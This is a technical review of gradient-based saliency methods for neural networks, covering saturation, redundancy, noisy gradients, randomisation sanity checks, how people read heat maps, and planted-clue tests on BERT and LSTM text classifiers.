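Some researchers use gradient norms to find the relevant parts of very long texts. In *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. They hid facts that led to the answer, and misleading facts that resembled them, among irrelevant documents and rare words. The model put considerable attention weight on irrelevant text, whether or not it answered correctly. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients separated both kinds of fact from the irrelevant text much more clearly.

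That score needs so much memory that even eight large graphics processors could handle only 12,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced it with the norm of the loss gradient for each token's embedding, which they found to be roughly proportional to the score. They treat a token as critical if its norm is at least the average for the text. This is a reasonable way to find passages to examine, but the critical tokens include the misleading facts as well as the helpful ones, so the method doesn't identify which facts the model relied on for its answer.

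Tang and colleagues then subtracted each low-scoring token's gradient from its embedding. Attention to the critical tokens rose almost tenfold, which they interpret as the removal of noise. But moving any embedding a small step against the gradient of the loss makes the correct answer more likely, whether or not the token was noise. Changing an equal number of random tokens by the same amount would show whether the effect depends on choosing low-scoring ones.

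*GradCuit* (2026) adjusts some of a model's internal vectors while the model works on a reasoning problem, then uses gradients to measure how strongly each generated token responds to those vectors. On three reasoning benchmarks, connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" had the largest gradient norms. The paper cites this as evidence that the vectors mainly affect how the model moves from one step to the next.

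These scores don't show which words of the original question the model used, because the gradients are taken with respect to the adjusted vectors, not the input embeddings. The high scores of connecting words may also have a simpler explanation. Many continuations are possible at the start of a new step, while the digits of a result may be almost certain once the calculation is written out. If the gradients come from log-probabilities, the softmax alone would make them smaller for the digits, even if the adjusted vectors had helped to determine the result.

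## Does a small gradient show that an input was ignored or forgotten?

A small gradient at one point cannot show that an input was ignored or forgotten. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be almost zero even when the input decides the output. In the parking example, the arrival time determined the charge, but changing it slightly made no difference. Neural networks also have regions where small input changes barely affect the output, and some of these regions exist because the network stores information well.

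### A stored bit with almost no gradient

Take a recurrent network whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = \tanh(5h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The tanh function keeps the state between −1 and 1. If $x_1 = 1$ and all later inputs are zero, then $h_1$ is 0.76, $h_2$ is 0.9990 and $h_3$ is 0.9999. If $x_1 = -1$ instead, $h_3$ is −0.9999. The first input therefore determines whether the state settles near 1 or −1.

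The slope of tanh is 1 minus the square of its value, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = 5(1-h_3^2)\cdot 5(1-h_2^2)\cdot(1-h_1^2) \approx 0.00092 \times 0.0098 \times 0.42 \approx 0.000004$$

Each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.0009. By $h_{10}$ it has fallen to about $2 \times 10^{-27}$, yet the state still has the sign of $x_1$. Other values of $x_1$ show where the change in $h_3$ takes place:

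| $x_1$ | $h_3$ | Gradient of $h_3$ with respect to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.00017 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| −1 | −0.9999 | 0.000004 |

Almost all of the change happens between −0.1 and 0.1. The tiny gradient at $x_1 = 1$ accurately reflects the effect of small changes, because the network has lost the difference between 1 and 0.5, although it has kept the sign.

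A scaled map would be even more misleading. The gradient for $x_3$ is only about 0.00018, but that is about 48 times the gradient for $x_1$, so $x_3$ would get the darkest colour even though changing it from 0 to −1 lowers $h_3$ by only 0.0006. Differentiating the state instead of the output, as Verwimp and colleagues did, would not help either, because $h_3$ is already the state.

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) studied this one-neuron network and called its behaviour latching. When the recurrent weight is above 1, the state has two attractors, one positive and one negative. Once the state has settled at one of them, later inputs below a critical size cannot change its sign, however long they last. For a weight of 5, the critical size is about 3.03, so a state that has settled at the positive attractor stays positive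 even with an input of −3 at every later step.

They then proved that when any network stores a bit robustly at such an attractor, the derivative of its current state with respect to an early state goes to zero as time passes. Storing a bit robustly means that the state stays in a region where repeated updates shrink small differences. Noise in a later input changes the state slightly, and the network resists the noise by shrinking that change. The same shrinking removes the effect of a small change to the first input. Outside the region, small differences grow, and noise can push the state towards the wrong attractor.

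Bengio and colleagues studied why such networks are hard to train. They let backpropagation adjust the first three inputs of the one-neuron network, followed these with random noise, and required the network's final value to have a particular sign. With sequences of 20 steps, training was very unlikely to succeed if the noise was strong or the recurrent weight started out small, and with much longer sequences it was extremely difficult. Training failed because of the same tiny gradient that would appear in a saliency map.

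The theorem does not cover every kind of memory. A memory cell with a forget gate of exactly 1 keeps a running total, so the gradient for an early input stays at 1. But the cell also adds up all the noise it receives. A low score for a distant token could therefore mean either that the network has forgotten the token or that it has stored something about it very securely.

### Saturation inside a network

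The latch is a case of saturation, which can also happen without recurrence. Sarpong and Commey give an example that corresponds to the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the function rises by 0.993, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. Multiplying that slope by the size of the change would underestimate the effect of removing $x$ by a factor of about 29.

Whether a small gradient misleads can depend on the replacement. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the function $\log(1+e^z)$ as an example. At $z = -10$, its slope is about 0.000045. Raising $z$ to 5 increases the function from almost zero to about 5, while lowering $z$ to −20 makes practically no difference. (The second derivative at −10 is also about 0.000045, so a second-order method would miss the rise as well.)

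Attention can saturate too. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score 7 higher than another. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.9991 and 0.0009, and the slope of either weight is about 0.0009. A small change to the first token's key hardly changes the weights, but replacing the token with one whose key matches the query poorly could shift nearly all the attention to the other token.

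*AtP* (2024) lists saturated attention and cancellation between positive and negative effects among the reasons why gradients can miss important components of a language model. Cancellation occurs, for example, when one route through a network computes $x^2$, another computes $-2x$, and the output is their sum. At $x = 1$, the routes have slopes of 2 and −2, so the total gradient is zero, but setting $x$ to 0 changes the output from −1 to 0.

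Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that looking for saturated units is not a good way to find misleading gradients in language models. They replaced activations inside models and compared the actual change in the output with the change that the gradient predicted. The main source of error was the curvature (how quickly the slope changes) of the network between the replaced unit and the output. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the replaced unit, and the two were practically uncorrelated (0.04). Zhang and Wang studied internal activations, but the same problem probably applies to input embeddings, which have even more of the network between them and the output.

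### Redundant inputs

A gradient can also be zero because another input is enough to produce the output. Consider

$$y = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose $y = a + b - ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $y$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1. The derivative of $y$ is $1-b$ with respect to $a$ and $1-a$ with respect to $b$, so both derivatives are zero at $a = b = 1$. Setting only one input to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

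Ablation reveals saturation, but removing one input at a time gives the same misleading result here as the gradient. Strictly speaking, the output doesn't rely on $a$ as long as $b$ is present, but it does rely on the pair. For example, if a document mentions the date of a meeting twice, deleting either sentence might leave a language model's answer about the date unchanged, even if the model used both sentences.

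Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this to a firing squad, an analogy they take from Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. If only one soldier is stopped, the prisoner still dies, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes it seem that neither caused the death.

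They found such redundancy inside attention layers and called it attention self-repair. If $r_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ is its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial r_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output. When the positions with large weights carry the same information, their $g$ values are equal and the corresponding terms disappear.

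Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.98, and its gradient with respect to the first score is $0.49 \times 0.02$, or about 0.01. Removing the first position shifts most of its weight to the second, so the output falls only to 0.96. Removing the first two positions reduces it to 0. Edin and colleagues report that self-repair occurred with all the inputs and language models they tested.

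Self-repair may distort a map of input gradients less than this example suggests. A token affects an attention layer through its value vector as well as its attention score. In the example, a small change to the first value still changes the output by 49 per cent of that amount. The token can therefore still have high saliency in the map, although its gradient does not reflect much of why the head attended to it.

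### Low scores for time steps that an LSTM needed

Misleading gradients are easy to construct by hand. To test whether trained networks also have them, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) used artificial data in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each example had 100 time steps with 100 numbers per step, drawn from random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a block of steps and features called the box, they added 1 to every number for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Everything outside the box was noise, so a network could do better than chance only by using the box.

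They trained several networks to tell the two classes apart, including an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with max pooling (which keeps the largest value each element of the state reaches at any step), and their own design, input-cell attention. At every step, input-cell attention feeds the LSTM a weighted combination of all inputs so far, which gives early inputs a short route to the output.

| Box position | Network | Accuracy | Overlap | Distance |
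|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (steps 0–30) | LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| Earlier | LSTM with max pooling | 99.9% | 0.002 | 1.006 |
| Earlier | LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0% | 0.103 | 0.914 |
| Middle (steps 30–70) | LSTM | 98.6% | 0.000 | 1.003 |
| Middle | LSTM with max pooling | 100.0% | 0.001 | 1.004 |
| Middle | LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0% | 0.124 | 0.891 |
| Latter (steps 70–100) | LSTM | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.985 |
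| Latter | LSTM with max pooling | 100.0% | 0.002 | 1.006 |
| Latter | LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0% | 0.110 | 0.903 |

Higher overlap and lower distance are better. The LSTM reached 98.6 per cent accuracy on the middle box with an overlap of 0.000. It must have used the box and carried information from it across 30 steps of noise, even though its gradients at the box were tiny.

For the earlier box, however, the LSTM's accuracy of 53.4 per cent was close to guessing. It had hardly learned to use the box, so a blank map may be right. The ordinary LSTM also stayed between 49 and 53 per cent, with an overlap of 0.000, on each of three further datasets, one with boxes in varying positions and two with several boxes per example. Most of the blank maps therefore came from networks that had failed to learn the task, and they are not evidence that gradients missed something the network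 used.

The overlap score needs caution as well. Even on the latter box, where the LSTM was perfectly accurate and the information came last, it reached only 0.019. Its formula is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is one input number and $R_i$ is the size of its gradient. This compares the gradients with the input itself, including the noise. If the box fills 30 per cent of the input, a perfect map with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere would score about 0.23. A useless map with 1 everywhere would score about 0.54.

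The score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their pattern. If all the gradients are small, multiplying them by ten raises the overlap almost tenfold, although the scaled map looks the same. An overlap of 0.000 therefore shows that the gradients were small, but not where the largest ones were. For example, the max-pooling network was almost perfectly accurate for all three boxes but never scored above 0.002.

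The distance measure adds up the differences between the map and a perfect map, then divides by the size of the box. A blank map scores exactly 1. The LSTM's score of 1.003 on the middle box means that its gradients outside the box added up to slightly more than those inside, assuming that no gradient exceeded 1. This supports the claim that the map missed the box. But the measure also penalises gradients above 1, which a reviewer questioned in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. The same reviewer found the reasoning behind the overlap score unclear.

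Ismail and colleagues explain the low scores with a derivation that multiplies the gradient by a forget-gate factor and an output-gate factor at every step. This overstates the decay, because only the forget gate applies at every step along the memory cell's direct route. The output gate matters there only when the network finally reads the cell. An LSTM with forget gates near 1 can therefore preserve a gradient for many steps, although the LSTMs in their experiments did not.

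A test on brain scans does not use the overlap score. Each recording ended with a rest period, and networks had to identify which task the person had been performing. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's highest-scoring inputs came from that period. Removing the top 10 per cent of inputs in the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the inputs that scored highest for the network with input-cell attention lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent.

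The ordinary LSTM therefore relied more on inputs selected using another network's map than on inputs selected using its own. This is better evidence than the overlap scores because it measures reliance in the network that the map is supposed to explain. But it comes from one dataset, and the drop in accuracy may depend on what replaced the removed inputs.

### When a small gradient does limit reliance

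Small gradients do limit reliance if they are small everywhere between the original input and its replacement. This follows from the mean value theorem, which says that the average slope between two points must equal the actual slope somewhere between them. If the gradient norm is at most $B$ along the whole straight line from $x$ to $x'$, then

$$|F(x') - F(x)| \le B\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

For example, suppose that the embeddings of "dog" and "baby" are 2 units apart and the gradient norm never exceeds 0.001 on the line between them. Swapping the words can then change the output by at most 0.002. In the latch, the average slope between −1 and 1 is about 1, so the gradient must reach that value somewhere between them, even if it is very small at both ends.

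Checking the gradient at every word in the vocabulary would not be enough, because the embeddings are separate points. If the latch received only inputs of 1 and −1, its gradient would be about 0.000004 at both, yet swapping one for the other would still reverse the output. Sampling a few points along the line can also fail, since the gradients at 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 are all below 0.0002.

Zhang and Wang faced a similar difficulty when they bounded the error that remains after allowing for both slope and curvature. Their bound depends on the largest change in curvature along the path, which they estimated from three points, so it is useful in practice but not guaranteed. It held in 82 per cent of the cases they tested in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

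When inputs are redundant, gradients have to be checked over a wider range of values. In $y = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$ with $b$ fixed at 1, the gradient for $a$ is zero at every value of $a$, so removing $a$ alone changes nothing. This does not rule out an effect from removing both inputs, because the gradient for $a$ rises to 1 when $b$ falls to 0. To guarantee that a joint change has no effect, we have to check the gradients at every combination of input values along the way.

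The same reasoning can prove that a recurrent network forgets. Bengio and colleagues cite a theorem that an update brings any two states in a convex region closer together if the norm of its derivative is below 1 throughout that region. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) If the norm is at most 0.9 for every state and input, less than 1 per cent of any difference between two states remains after 50 steps with the same inputs. The latch doesn't meet this condition because its update has a slope of 5 at zero. Two states on the same side of zero eventually move closer together, but states on opposite sides stay apart.

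The theorem of Wang and colleagues on exponential decay in state space layers supplies a bound of the right kind, because it holds for every permitted input. If these inputs form a convex set and $A_{\max}$ is the largest retention factor for any of them, the mean value theorem gives

$$|y_t(x') - y_t(x)| \le C A_{\max}^{\,t-s}\,|x'_s - x_s|$$

for two inputs that differ only at position $s$. The bound holds whatever the other inputs are, so one can change several tokens in turn and add up the bounds. Redundancy cannot defeat it.

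Wang and colleagues do not calculate the constant $C$ for any model, so their theorem cannot show that a particular model has stopped relying on a token 1,000 positions back. It proves only that a single layer must eventually lose a distant input. In their proof, $C$ contains the factor $A_{\max}/(1-A_{\max})$, which grows without limit as the retention factor approaches 1. At a retention factor of 0.99, it equals 99, and the exponential term takes about 460 tokens to cancel it. At 0.9999, it equals 9,999, and cancelling it takes about 92,000 tokens, even if everything else in $C$ equals 1.

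## Does a large gradient show that the output depends on that input?

A large gradient means that a very small change in an input would have a large effect on the output, but the input may never change enough to matter. Graves therefore warns against equating sensitivity with importance. For example, if every image in a collection has the same background colour, a network can be very sensitive to the corner pixel even though that pixel is always the same.

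This can happen because training may never change the weight on an input. Suppose a network multiplies the corner pixel by a weight $w$ and adds the result to the rest of its calculation. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ has the pixel's value as a factor, so if the pixel is always black and black is stored as 0, the slope is always zero. Unless training also penalises large weights, $w$ then keeps its random starting value, and the pixel's gradient reflects only that value.

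Many language models receive the same start marker before every text, and its gradient can be large, partly because of attention sinks. Deleting the marker might disrupt the model's predictions, but the marker can't help explain why one text leads to "barking" and another to "crying", because both texts begin with it.

### Input range and steep slopes

The range over which an input varies matters as much as the slope. Take $y = 10a + b$, where $a$ typically varies by 0.01 and $b$ by 1:

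| Input | Gradient | Typical change | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the gradient for $a$ is ten times the gradient for $b$, but $a$ has a tenth of the effect on the output. This is why Graves discounts the larger gradients for the pen's horizontal position, which varies less than its vertical position.

Multiplying each gradient by the input's typical change would correct the ranking in this example. The correction is harder for text because some positions have many more plausible alternatives than others, even though all positions share one embedding table and therefore the same units. In "Can you stop the dog from", thousands of nouns could replace "dog", but few words could replace "from".

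The correction also fails when the slope itself changes quickly. In $y = 0.01\sin(1000a) + b$, the gradient for $a$ is again 10 at $a = 0$. But the sine term stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so no change to $a$ can change $y$ by more than 0.02. The gradient for $a$ also falls to zero at about $a = 0.0016$, so a saliency map would rank $a$ far above $b$ at $a = 0$ and below $b$ at about $a = 0.0016$.

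### From tiny steps to real replacements

In practice, a token would be replaced by another token, whose embedding lies some distance away. The gradient norm measures how quickly the output changes for a tiny step in the most effective direction, and that direction may not lead to any token.

Suppose again that the input gradient is (0.3, −0.4) for "dog" and (0.06, 0.08) for "the", so "dog" scores 0.5 and "the" scores 0.1. Suppose also that the step from "dog" to "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and the step from "the" to "that" is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The dot product of gradient and step is 0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "the". To first order, replacing "dog" with "cat" therefore leaves the logit unchanged, while replacing "the" with "that" raises it by 0.1, even though "dog" has five times the score.

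Poor alignment becomes more likely as embeddings gain dimensions. If the directions from one token to 50,000 others were random, then with 2,000-dimensional embeddings, the best-aligned direction would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the gradient. Even the most favourable replacement would then have about a tenth of the effect calculated from the gradient's norm for a step of that length. Real embeddings aren't random, and gradients may line up with meaningful directions, such as from singular to plural, so the real cosine could be considerably higher.

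The first-order estimate may also fail over such a distance. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 0 and 1, and the network computes $10x(1-x)$. The output is 0 for both tokens, so swapping them doesn't change it. But the slope is 10 at the first and −10 at the second, so both get a high score. The network only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them may have little to do with its task.

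Graves argues that adding random noise to the pixels of training images is unlikely to help a network handle new images, because it produces speckled versions of the same images rather than substantially different ones. Similarly, a slightly altered embedding of "dog" is closer to a noisy version of "dog" than to another word.

Redundancy can also make a large gradient misleading. In the earlier example of attention self-repair, the gradient for the first value was 0.49, but removing that position lowered the output by only 0.02.

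Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar mismatch in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye measured the size of the loss gradient for each of 20 components' weights, then replaced each component's output with its average and measured the drop in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In the sorting networks, replacing one of the components ranked too high by gradient size lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while replacing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the drop predicted from the individual results, but that ratio isn't adjusted for the number of components replaced together. The gradients were also taken with respect to weights, not inputs, so the result applies to input gradients only by analogy.

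### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Many networks contain rectifiers, functions that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectifier has a slope of either 1 or 0, so the network's gradient can jump whenever one switches on or off. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017) studied these jumps in networks that turn one number into another, with 200 rectifiers per layer and random starting weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slopes at neighbouring inputs were similar. With 24 layers, the slopes resembled white noise, so the slope at one input was almost no help in predicting the slope at the next.

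Their proof treats the gradient as a sum over all routes through active rectifiers. In each layer, half of the rectifiers are active for a typical input, and half of those are also active for a second typical input. Each layer therefore halves the share of routes that the two inputs have in common. After $L$ layers, the correlation between their gradients is $1/2^L$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 24 layers.

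Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce this effect. In networks with $L$ layers that have skip connections and also normalise the values in each layer, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is about 0.1 for 100 layers.

Both results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the problem to lessen during training. Transformers have skip connections, and many use smoother activation functions than rectifiers, so their gradients are probably less erratic. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists shattering among the known problems of gradient methods, but it cites Balduzzi and colleagues, whose experiments did not include language models.

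*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a more general reason for noisy gradients by describing a network's output as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so differentiating multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency $\omega$. A wave with a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000 contributes a hundredth as much to the output as a wave with a height and frequency of 1, but ten times as much to the gradient. Small, rapid fluctuations can therefore dominate a saliency map even when they hardly affect the output.

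However, a noisy map isn't necessarily wrong. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that image networks with rectifiers sometimes rely on individual pixels. When they do, a scattered map might be accurate, and smoothing it could make it less faithful.

Some evidence suggests that maps for text models are fairly stable. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much a map changed when they shifted the input slightly. The average score over ten inputs (lower is more stable) was 0.26 for an image classifier and 0.03 for BERT, a transformer they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. These scores don't establish how noisy BERT's plain gradients are, because the maps averaged the gradient along a line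 from a blank input to the real one, which removes some noise, and because pixels and embeddings have different scales.

### Tests with randomised networks

A saliency map that looked the same for every network couldn't explain any particular one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test explanation methods for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could only memorise these labels, since they no longer had anything to do with the images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

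The networks were Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and several small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When the weights became random, the methods behaved very differently:

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Differentiates the class's logit with respect to each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
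| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at each rectifier | Map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the maps of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the input or its difference from a blank image | Map looks similar, but its signs change |

The plain gradient also changed substantially when the labels were random. With gradient times input, the original picture can remain visible even when the gradients are random, because each pixel's score is its gradient multiplied by its value. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

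The plain gradient passed these tests, but random noise would have passed too, because each new set of random scores is unrelated to the last. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that uncorrelated noise does extremely well on one of the test's similarity measures. The noise in gradients may therefore have helped them pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a version of the weight test that uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise.

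Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation was clearly better than the plain gradient at finding the parts that mattered, although it had failed the randomisation test. The two kinds of test can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. This result doesn't settle which method is more faithful, because replacing whole patches may favour methods with smooth maps.

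Part of a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when a network's weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to part of an image, that part can't affect the output, so its score should stay at zero when only the later layers are randomised. The architecture can also impose a pattern on the maps. In the Mamba models of Wang and colleagues, influence faded with distance even before training, so a method that gave distant tokens low scores in both trained and untrained models would be right about both.

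The test's result also depends on the task. Most photographs in the original tests contained one central object, which the maps of both a trained and an untrained network might highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, created tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network. The published evidence is mainly example images, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that no such check can establish a method's validity independently of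 the task.

A saliency map can also change when it shouldn't. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change a gradient map without changing any prediction. The randomisation tests can't detect this fault, because a map fails them only by staying the same.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the weight randomisation test to BERT, using integrated gradients. The median cosine similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation was close to zero. They conclude that maps for text are more sensitive to the weights than maps for images.

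This result doesn't carry over directly to gradient norms, because integrated gradients can be negative and norms can't. The scores (5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5) are highest at opposite ends of a text, yet their cosine similarity is 0.41. A test of gradient norms would need another measure, such as rank correlation.

### How people read heat maps

People can misread even an accurate map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 shaded sentences to each of 50 people and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shading was random, so if the words themselves consistently affected the ratings, that effect had to come from the readers.

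The shading had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people mostly followed the map. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight characters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Word length and sentence length also affected ratings in a German study with 25 people. Word length had an effect again in a third study, which used scores from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of word length.

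The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random shading, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat the two words as a phrase. A dark but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. When the shading came from SHAP, another attribution method, the word on the right influenced ratings within phrases instead of the word on the left, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

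Readers also bring their own ideas about which words should matter. In the English study by Schuff and colleagues, participants believed that the model was judging sentiment, and they rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the shading alone would explain. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. A network might well depend on a full stop, and a reader who dismisses it misses information that the map could add to common sense. The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence for the effect of word length. Comments in the German study also suggested it, but sentiment had no significant effect in the study with integrated gradients.

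## How often do gradient maps find the inputs a model is known to rely on?

When researchers plant a clue that decides a network's answer, gradient maps find it almost every time in some networks and only about half the time in others. Results vary even more on ordinary text, partly because it is harder to establish what the network relied on. Looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it is right. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four maps of one film-review sentence for the same classifier. The gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two other methods give it the lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to people's names would not know which map to believe.

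### Planting, removing and retraining

To plant a clue, researchers add an artificial token to some of the training texts and make it decide the label. If the trained network depends on the token, a faithful map should rank it highest. But the clue is much simpler than most evidence in ordinary text, so a method that finds it may still miss subtler evidence. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) consider this one of the most valid kinds of test, but object that a network may behave very differently on texts without a planted clue.

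Ablation can test a map on ordinary text. The researcher removes or masks the highest-scoring tokens and compares the damage with that from removing random ones. But texts with missing tokens are unnatural, so a network may fail because the input is strange rather than because it has lost information. BERT and its successor RoBERTa, for example, are trained to fill in masked words, but usually with only 12 or 15 per cent of the words masked. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) gave fully masked texts to RoBERTa models they had trained in the usual way on various tasks, and the models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class.

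ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, trains a new network on masked inputs so that it is used to the gaps. The researcher masks the highest-scoring parts of every training example, trains the new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the removed parts were important, the new network should do badly. Because this is not the network that produced the maps, the result measures how well a method works for an architecture and a task, and is little evidence about any particular trained network.

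### Planted clues in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Bastings and colleagues used three collections of English text: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9 per cent were toxic. They added three kinds of clue to the label, using special tokens that did not occur in the original texts. With a single-token clue, "#0" or "#1" indicates the label on its own. With a token in context, either token does so only if another special token is also present. With an ordered pair, "#0" and "#1" are both present, and the first one indicates the label.

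The researchers made each artificial example by picking a text at random, inserting the clue at random positions and setting the label to match the clue, regardless of the text's content. These examples made the training sets 20 per cent larger. For the two-token clues, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a network could not safely rely on that token alone.

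They trained a BERT classifier and a bidirectional LSTM on each of the nine resulting datasets and checked that the networks had learned the clues. On new texts that all contained a clue, every network was at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Networks trained only on the original data were 50 per cent accurate on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the rest of the text did not reveal the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

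The table gives the precision of the maps, the share of top-scoring tokens that belonged to the clue. Precision is based on only the top token for single-token clues and on the top two tokens for the others.

| Text | Clue | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, signed mean | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2 | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
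| SST2 | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

For BERT, the gradient norm reached a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets, and its lowest score was 0.87. For the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 on the six datasets with two-token clues. A map would score 0.5 if it found one token of every pair and missed the other. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to check the top 13 tokens on average to find both tokens of an ordered pair, and the top 26 to find both tokens of a clue in context. The score of 0.37 for the single-token clue understates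 how well the map did, because that token's average rank was 2.

The accuracy checks do not rule out a network that reacted to "#0" or "#1" without looking for the other token of a clue in context. Such a network would also have been 100 per cent accurate on the artificial test texts, and a map that missed the other token would be correct. This probably does not explain most of the LSTM's low scores, because other methods found both tokens much more often. One of them, which masks random sets of words and records the effect, had a precision of 0.84 for the clue in context on SST2.

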